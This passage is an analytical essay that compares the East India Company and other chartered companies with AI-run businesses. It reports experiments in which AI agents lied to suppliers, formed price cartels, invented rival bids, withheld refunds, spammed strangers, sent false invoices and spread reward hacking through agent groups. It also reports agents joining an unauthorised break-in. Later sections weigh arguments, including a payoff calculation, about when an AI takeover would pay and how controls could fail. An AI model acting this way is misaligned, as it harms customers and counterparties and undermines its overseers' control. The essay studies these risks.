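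Companies also chose where to trade. Gallagher and Robinson mention that when Russia refused to open its markets, Britain encouraged grain-growing in the Ottoman empire, whose government was easier to pressure. If companies also preferred governments they could pressure, weak hosts would be more common among their trading partners than in the world as a whole.

The conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. A divided court contains people who will lend to an invader, fight for him and pay his officers, while a strong ruler can prevent all of that. The company also caused some of the conditions itself. Awadh's army was useless by the 1790s partly because its rulers had been paying for the company's troops instead.

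Two conditions that fit eight cases are easy to find when the outcomes are already known, so these two need testing on other companies. The Dutch West India Company drove the Portuguese from the Gold Coast of West Africa, fought African states there in the 1660s and 1690s, and kept its forts until the 1790s, but it never ruled far inland. Perhaps the African states were too strong, or perhaps the company could get what it wanted from the coast. Either explanation would fit the pattern, so the case is a weak test until someone shows which is true.

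## What businesses run by AI have done so far

By early December 2026, AI systems had run vending machines, a café and about two dozen small online businesses. Almost all the well-documented ones were experiments, and most lost money. People owned these businesses, but an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser) made most of the decisions, so they count as AI-run. Some of the most striking results come from simulations, in which the customers and suppliers were also software.

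### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

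Claudius lost money, largely because it charged too little. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to people who pestered it and sold tungsten cubes, first ordered as a joke, for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this two-day episode.

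The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described that December in *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. It opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. People still stocked the shelves, and they had to approve purchases because Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything itself.

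Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks Cash made a poor manager because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. The directors of the chartered companies had a different problem, because their men abroad did not share their goals.

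Claudius twice came close to breaking the law in this phase, apparently through ignorance. An employee suggested a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, but backed down when a person objected.

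Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to outwit a similar shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic attributes much of this to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends.

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven machines, with total sales of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

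### Simulated vending machines

The founders of Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of this business. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the AI agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers online and emails them its orders, and another AI model writes their replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week.

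The best model in that first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with cash and unsold goods worth $2,218 on average. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet was erratic, and in at least one of its five runs it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account.

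The current version is harder because some suppliers cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In the instructions reproduced in *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs tells the agent to maximise profit and warns that only its bank balance after a year counts. In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Scores have risen quickly. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The table gives average balances for models running a vending machine alone and describes conduct from both versions of the benchmark. Most details come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

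| Model | Balance after a simulated year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others to make money |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
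| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing about thirty times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; never joined a cartel |

The models are still not very good at this. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. If that is right, the best model earns about a quarter of that amount. *AutoVend* (2026), a separate simulation, tested five AI agents on a network of machines at several sites, where every restocking visit cost money. Four did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

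The highest earner in the table never lied, so a model did not have to cheat to do well. Among the Claude models, though, better-behaved models have tended to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model fixed prices less than earlier models did and showed none of their deception, but also scored lower. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels, and in solo runs it made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. Giving up cartels can't have caused that drop, because a solo run has no rivals to fix prices with.

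### Lies and cartels

Some of the lies were clearly profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This test is sensible because models often misremember prices.

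Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines how another Claude model, Fable 5, fixed prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These samples are small, and if the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

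Fable 5 seems to have known that it was breaking the rules. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The Dutch company had tried something similar by controlling who could sell rice to Banda, though Fable 5's competitor could lose only simulated money.

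The same model refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. Or the model may have refused simply because insurance fraud is more obviously a crime than a private agreement on soda prices.

The cartels were not very stable. In an Arena test in summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. As on Banda, each seller gained by secretly breaking the agreement, and no court could enforce it.

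Opus 5 also invented rival bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that this doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a live business. The models sometimes realise they are in a simulation. Fable 5 thought it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better, so tests with real money are useful even though they are much smaller.

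### Real money and real customers

Bottleneck Labs, another testing company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, a computer, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent improved the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for ways to advertise it. The agent lied and sent spam. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

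The company repeated the test with seven models, giving each of them $300, a computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the models sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and bombarded them with emails. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

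Models have also deceived real people when told to make money, so their conduct can't be explained entirely by their knowing that a test is simulated. The deception was not profitable in these cases. The seven agents spent about $360 on real purchases, while the computing to run them cost around $2,800, more than all their starting money combined.

The most recent test began on 30 November 2026, when Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to create further AI agents (Hamza Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). People set the rules but did not help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, which ruled out the spam seen in the Bottleneck tests. They also had to offer easy refunds and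 deliver within 24 hours.

The agents thought of the businesses themselves, including a translation service and one that printed funeral programmes at short notice. All fifteen lost money. These totals come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
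| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. All fifteen businesses lost money, so one that did nothing would have beaten them. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Astra had worked this out, though Andon Labs thought it reached that conclusion more out of pessimism than from the data. Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money by then.

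Andon Labs has also given AI agents more lasting businesses to run. It signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and handed an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The title may overstate the café's success, since Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, or roughly $5,000, before costs. Another agent, Luna, runs a shop with a three-year lease and human employees.

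### Agents that spend for their owners

Far more people use AI agents to buy things than to run companies. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, but only through accounts the user has connected. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

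These agents deal with other agents, but they aren't businesses, because they spend their owners' money for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained on behalf of people who had things to buy or sell. One offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its owner had let it choose a present for itself.

### How agents influence one another

Most of these tests involved one agent or a handful. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied much larger groups, running 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the others, and agents that had started cheating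 also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The result matters for any firm that employs many agents, although Vaid's agents were not running businesses. An agent could look honest when tested alone but cheat when other agents are present. Rejecting bad work also seems to be a weak deterrent once other agents have seen that work.

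Groups of agents have caused harm outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluator METR.

### The limits of small businesses

Two small testing companies produced most of the results on AI-run businesses, and they had reason to publicise the strangest ones. Ordinary firms that let AI systems set prices or order stock rarely publish what the systems write to suppliers, so nobody knows how often the systems lie in normal trade.

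The evidence shows that some current models lie, collude and withhold refunds when their instructions reward profit, and that others earn as much or more without doing so. It comes from businesses with at most a few thousand dollars, whose owners could void an invoice or close an account the same day. None of these businesses commanded armed force or governed anyone, so we can't tell from their record what an AI system would do if it could take a supplier's goods instead of haggling over them.

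## Whether AI-run enterprises would follow the same path

The AI-run shops and vending machines of 2025 and 2026 were too small to threaten anyone. People who worry about conquest by AI, and people who dismiss the possibility, are thinking of a later economy in which AI systems do most of the work. In April 2025, people debating that economy began discussing the East India Company.

### An argument on a podcast

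The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize. Patel had invested in the company, which aims to automate all work. Both founders expected AI to transform the economy, but not soon. Erdil guessed that AI would not be able to do everything a remote worker can until about 2045. Patel asked them a question from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about when an AI economy would have more physical power than people.

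Erdil asked why anyone would expect a separate AI economy. Besiroglu said it would be more efficient for AIs to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island". Patel answered that earlier conquerors had used the local economy too. The Spanish in America relied on local labour to mine silver, and the East India Company had few British people in India.

Erdil conceded that AIs would eventually be far more powerful than humans and could probably take over if they somehow all agreed to. But he didn't think a great imbalance of power made that inevitable, since the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. Patel suggested that Guatemala just wasn't worth much to the United States. Erdil thought that was only part of the reason. AIs would begin as a small part of the workforce and grow inside an economy with established norms and rules, and they would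 lose something by undermining those rules. By the time they were strong enough to rob people, they would already have almost all the income, so they would gain little from robbery.

Patel replied that the company "could have just kept trading with the Mughals" but took over instead. Erdil agreed that it had started by trading but declined to go into the subject. Turning to AI, he doubted that AIs would act as a group just because they were all AIs, any more than young people combine against the old. He also asked whether anyone could imagine the AIs of the day doing such a thing.

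Patel thought that copies of one AI might cooperate more easily with each other than with humans. He added that conquerors don't need to be united. Cortés had to break off his conquest of Mexico to fight Spaniards who had come to arrest him, and the Aztecs still lost. Patel also mentioned OpenAI research in which models planned, in their written reasoning, to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared that to giving schoolchildren a test with the answers on the back.

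### When AIs already earn most of the income

Erdil's point about income can be checked with a small calculation. Let s be the share of all income that AIs already earn, d the share of output that a takeover would destroy, and p its chance of success. If the takeover works, the AIs get everything that is left, and if it fails they get nothing. It then pays them only if

p > s/(1 − d)

| AIs' share of income | Chance of success needed if takeover destroys 10% of output | If it destroys 2% |
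|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 25% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 56% | 51% |
| 80% | 89% | 82% |
| 95% | Never pays | 97% |

Erdil's argument holds for AIs that earn 95 per cent of the income, but not for AIs that earn 5 per cent, which have very little to lose. The English company had similarly little to lose in the 1750s. Its yearly dividend was about a twelfth of what Bengal paid in taxes in 1765–66, and its army could already beat the nawab's.

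Much therefore depends on whether AI-run businesses become rich before or after they become able to take over. Erdil expects very fast economic growth, but he thinks AIs will start as a small part of the workforce and spread through the existing economy, which would probably make them rich first. He and Kokotajlo debated the subject again in November 2026, when Erdil was working at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI research would speed itself up enough to produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A sudden jump like that could give AIs enormous abilities while people still owned nearly everything. The two also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and how much can be inferred from the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

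The calculation assumes that AIs want only income. The English at Calcutta strengthened their fort to protect what they already had, and the nawab reasonably saw this as a threat. An AI-run business that its owners could switch off might also seek more power to protect what it had.

### Settlement instead of war

Besiroglu also argued that even if AIs had a lot to gain from domination, a war would waste some of that gain, so both sides should prefer to negotiate. Patel brought up the Opium Wars, saying that China's settlement with Britain may have been better than fighting on but was worse than never having met the British.

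Besiroglu thought people were naive about what causes conflict. He said wars need something besides different values, such as a mistake about each side's military strength, or ground that one side considers sacred and refuses to trade. This is close to Fearon's theory, but Besiroglu did not mention the cause that explains the most about the chartered companies, which is that one side can't believe the other's promises. The nawabs of Awadh could not rely on the East India Company to stop asking for money once it had troops in their country. People would have the same difficulty with an AI much stronger than they were. Inspectors might be able to test an AI's intentions in ways nobody could test a governor-general's, but its promise would mean little if a new model with different aims replaced it a year later.

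Patel objected that the argument rules out a war but not a takeover, because people might see that they were "totally outmatched" and accept small concessions. Besiroglu said a peaceful change would worry him much less, since people would gain access to a far larger economy and better technology. Erdil added that he would be surprised if biological humans were still making all the important decisions in a million years, with or without AI.

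Awadh is good evidence for Patel's objection. After 1765 its rulers never fought the company. They negotiated, signed treaties and made payments, but by 1856 they had lost all their territory.

### Barnett on compromise

Matthew Barnett, a colleague of Erdil and Besiroglu, makes the case for peace in more detail. He argues that an AI that could own property could take a job and buy whatever it wanted with its wages, even if all it wanted was paperclips. An extremely capable AI would earn extremely high wages. A plot to seize power could fail, and each new ally would make it harder to keep secret. People could live on their capital and on welfare payments.

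Barnett expects AIs to respect human property partly out of habit, because they would inherit human laws and customs. They would also have a selfish reason to avoid setting a precedent for robbing the old and weak, since newer models will make every AI obsolete. He points out that almost no one fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not so far used violence to overpower him. He accepts that AIs might lawfully end up with almost all the wealth, and doesn't think that would be very bad.

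The online essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* argues that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. Five of the eight company cases ended in conquest instead, though famous conquests are over-represented among the eight.

The owners of the chartered companies respected property, but mainly each other's. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed the English company's shareholders their dividend out of Indian taxes. In 1869 Canada agreed to pay the Hudson's Bay Company for Rupert's Land, and nobody asked the people who lived there. Barnett's argument therefore seems to require not only the rule of law, but also that humans and AIs come under the same courts and that humans keep some influence over those courts. His point about obsolescence is stronger for AIs than it would have been for the companies, because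 no director in London expected to end up in the nawab's position.

### What an AI would have to want

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked when it would make sense for an AI to seek power over everyone else. The AI would need to make long plans, act on them, and know enough about the world to see takeover as an option. It would also have to care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI whose only task is to fetch coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a plan that takes a year.

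Such an AI would then have to weigh how likely it was to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much more it would gain from a takeover than from the best peaceful option, and how strongly it objected to the methods. Carlsmith thinks the older arguments for expecting an AI takeover mostly assume that success would be almost certain and that the AI would have many ways to succeed. If success is doubtful, or depends on one particular method such as hacking, the AI's other motives matter much more.

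This resembles the calculation that a company's owners faced before a war, except that it also includes scruples. Scruples did little to stop the companies. Admiral Watson would not sign the false treaty that Clive used to deceive Omichund, so somebody forged his signature. In a business with thousands of AI agents, a scruple that most of them shared might fail in the same way, because one agent without it could do what the others refused to do.

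A short time horizon discourages some kinds of violence and encourages others. Suppose conquering a province costs £500,000 and then brings in £100,000 a year after the costs of ruling it. Even if victory were certain, the conquest would take five years to pay for itself, so a manager who cared only about this year's profit would not attempt it. But the same manager might loot the province and leave.

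The economist Thompson (2025) models this problem in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In the model, an AI needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is the better option unless people will punish the theft. They will do so as long as punishing the AI hurts them less than losing the zinc.

He then removes people's protections one at a time. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI limits what it takes so that they stay. If they can't leave, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because ruined people produce less. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. The worst outcome therefore requires an impatient AI that nobody can punish or escape.

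Bengal is a difficult case for Thompson's point about patience. The company had good reason to protect a province that would pay taxes for decades, but its council raised the land tax during the famine of 1770. Thompson's ruler decides as a single mind, whereas the company acted through councillors in Calcutta who hoped to go home rich within a few years. Thompson's restraints also depend on people making something the AI wants and can't produce more cheaply without them.

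### Kokotajlo on small forces, and Miller on drift

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looks at conquests by adventurers. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. All three had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better, and quarrelled with other Europeans during their campaigns.

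Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won largely through diplomacy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Patel (2026), in *Si Sheppard*, likewise puts the local share of the conquistadors' forces at 99 per cent. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining people with AI advisers fighting people without them, rather than robots fighting humans. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and the advisers end up in charge.

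He says that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. The cases do show that a small force can conquer a large state, which is enough to answer people who call the idea absurd. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The English company failed against Aurangzeb in 1690, Chinese forces drove the Dutch company out of Taiwan in 1662, and Albuquerque's successors held Goa for centuries without conquering India.

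In January 2026, the economist James Miller cited the East India Company as a precedent for AI. In his account, the company began with narrow commercial goals and drifted into government as its leverage grew. He expects something similar from AI systems introduced to manage logistics, trade or finance. If such systems come to handle the information, money and enforcement that a society relies on, they could end up in control without a coup.

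"Drift" describes the period after 1765 well, when the company took over the nawab's taxes, then his treasury and his officials, while he stayed on his throne. But the word doesn't fit the events of 1757, when Clive joined a plot and fought a battle. It also leaves out the company's soldiers, without whom the nawab could have taken his taxes back.

### Means of force

A chartered company could buy cannon in London or Amsterdam and take them overseas. An AI-run business has no government charter entitling it to raise troops, and any large modern army could defeat a private one. For now, its position is much like that of the Dutch at Nagasaki, who traded under the rules of a state they could not overpower. This is a strong reason to expect it to follow the law. The lack of an army matters more than the lack of a charter, since the English company's first charter did not mention soldiers either.

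AI systems might instead gain control of weapons that governments own. Kokotajlo lists software that flies drones, aims anti-missile defences, breaks into computers and analyses military intelligence. He thinks a takeover might need no new physical technology. Miller cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while the plant operators' screens showed normal readings.

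The means of force may also come from somewhere other than commerce. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* a forecast by Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He was talking about systems that AI companies build in their own data centres. Such an AI would not need to trade for decades first, so the East India Company would be a poor guide to it.

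### A divided host

An AI-run business operating inside one country faces a single government with police, courts and a tax office. Its situation is far closer to that of a trading company in Tokugawa Japan than in Bengal in 1756. If an ordinary company attempted a coup, the police would stop it, and its competitors would take its customers in the meantime.

Governments are much less united with each other. Indian rulers hired company troops partly because a neighbour might hire them if they refused. A state that fears a rival has a similar reason to hand more of its defence to AI. The state's own officers and engineers might then lose the skills to manage without AI, much as Awadh's army decayed while the company's brigades did the fighting. Miller gives the older example of a Chinese general who let a Manchu army through the Great Wall in 1644 to help defeat rebels. The Manchus stayed and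 ruled China.

Erdil and Kokotajlo, who agree on little about timing, both said in November 2026 that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world is going to need a treaty on AI. Competition between states seems most likely to create this condition.

### People willing to serve

The companies easily found local soldiers, bankers and clerks because they paid on time. AI-run businesses could also hire people, and some already do. Most people working in an AI-run shop or warehouse would not think they were helping a conqueror, and most of the Bengali clerks who worked for the East India Company probably didn't think so either.

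As long as AIs depend on human workers, those workers can refuse to cooperate, just as many of the English company's own soldiers turned against it in 1857. The Hudson's Bay Company depended on its suppliers, and left them in possession of their country largely because nobody else could catch the beaver. Machines that could do all the work would remove both restraints. An AI-run enterprise would no longer need allies to win a war, or need the losers alive and working afterwards. This difference between AIs and the chartered companies points more clearly towards conquest than any other.

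It would also weaken Thompson's argument, because people could no longer bargain by threatening to produce less. On Banda, the company replaced the islanders with enslaved workers, which shows the danger of owners who want the land but not the people on it.

### Income from coercion

Bengal's taxes paid for the army that conquered much of the rest of India, and its farmland went on producing rice whoever collected the tax. A modern economy is harder to exploit through taxes because much of its wealth consists of skills, working relationships and trust, which an invader can't carry off and can easily destroy.

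Mines, power stations and data centres are more like farmland, because they stay where they are and would keep running for a new owner. Computers would be especially valuable to an AI, because it could use them to run more copies of itself. The English company needed years to recruit and drill the soldiers its taxes paid for. An AI that seized a data centre could have new copies working the same day, and they might help it seize another.

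Patel accepted one reason why AIs might leave people's property alone: most of the resources they could use are in space. That would make Earth less attractive than space, as Hudson Bay was less attractive than Bengal. But the factories are on Earth, so the argument seems weakest in the early years, when an AI would need them most.

### Agents and their owners

Anderson found that conquests without permission from the capital were much rarer in places with a telegraph. An owner can reach an AI agent in seconds, so on this evidence unauthorised ventures should be rarer. An AI manager also has no retirement to save for, and a gift like the one Mir Jafar gave Clive would not tempt it in the same way.

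An AI agent might have other goals, though, such as a high score on whatever its owner measures. If the owner measures sales, a customer could in effect bribe the agent by buying more. Fast messages also don't help an owner who has no time to read them. Clive had months to act before London heard from him, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour could do as much before anyone read its first report. AI agents have already worked together on things their developers did not want, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Patel (2026) discusses the break-in with one of its investigators in *Ajeya Cotra*.

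An AI in charge of other AIs might also have trouble controlling its agents. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could not trust the AIs it would have to send to do it.

Perfect obedience would not prevent conquests that the owners ordered. The Dutch directors ordered the conquest of Banda, and the English directors ordered the war of 1686. Charnock spent part of that war trying to make peace against the directors' wishes. An AI that carried out every order exactly would not have sought peace, and owners who wanted a conquest would no longer have to find people willing to fight it.

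### Rivals and copies

An AI-run business that broke the law would face both the police and other AI-run businesses. Many of those businesses would help stop it if they all wanted to keep their customers and property. An AI that escaped from its developer would also start with a tiny fraction of the developer's resources. Historically, competition between traders helped people on Hudson Bay, where the price of furs rose when a French trader arrived, but it made things worse on Banda, where the Dutch company turned to force to keep the English out.

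Two competing businesses could easily run on copies of the same AI model, whereas rival chartered companies relied on different people, such as Clive and Dupleix. If the copies recognised a common interest, they might mostly pretend to compete. They might also fail to cooperate, since AI vendors in Andon Labs' simulations often broke their price agreements. But those simulations had little at stake, and far more capable copies might behave differently. Even real competition between AIs might not protect people, just as fighting among the Spaniards did not protect the Aztecs.

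### Levers of control

Thompson lists possible punishments for an AI, including fines, limits on its electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and loss of a deposit paid to guarantee good behaviour. These are quicker than anything Parliament had, because people know where a data centre is and can cut its power, whereas an order took five months to reach Calcutta.

But a government will use such a punishment only if it would do less harm than it prevents. Lord North thought the company's directors were unfit to govern, but he rescued the company in 1773 and left them in place. Switching off a business that ran a country's hospitals or food supply would be harder still. Miller gives the example of OpenAI, whose board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was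 back within five days.

Without a charter, an AI-run enterprise would be harder for a government to control. The English East India Company had to ask Parliament to renew its powers about every twenty years, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away most of its trading rights. An ordinary business needs no such renewal. Britain could also count on the company's officers because they had families and property at home. An AI has neither, and if it had copies in another country, shutting it down in one place might not stop it.

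Britain was able to take 85 years to bring the East India Company fully under control because the company never threatened Britain itself. A government dealing with AI-run businesses might have much less time, and would itself be at risk.

### Stanger's "AI Raj"

The political scientist Allison Stanger also compares AI with the East India Company, but she is writing about companies run by people. She calls their power the "AI Raj", after the British Raj in India. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), she argues that private firms are taking on public functions, as the East India Company did when it collected taxes and administered justice. In her view, these firms are colonising humanity's accumulated knowledge.

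According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of her earlier essay, firms could gain this kind of power by capturing the systems that supply people with information, turning critical infrastructure into a weapon, or using cryptocurrency to escape public accountability. She compared this with DOGE, the cost-cutting body through which Elon Musk gained influence over American government agencies in 2025. The Ash Center likewise compares Musk's access to government systems with the way the company slowly acquired powers of government.

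Dalrymple makes the same kind of warning about technology companies. These claims do not depend on what AI systems want or whether they could run a business well. Stanger's complaint is about the owners, so she could be right even if every AI did exactly what its owners told it to do. Evidence that Musk or OpenAI has too much influence in Washington is therefore not evidence that an AI-run enterprise would turn to conquest.
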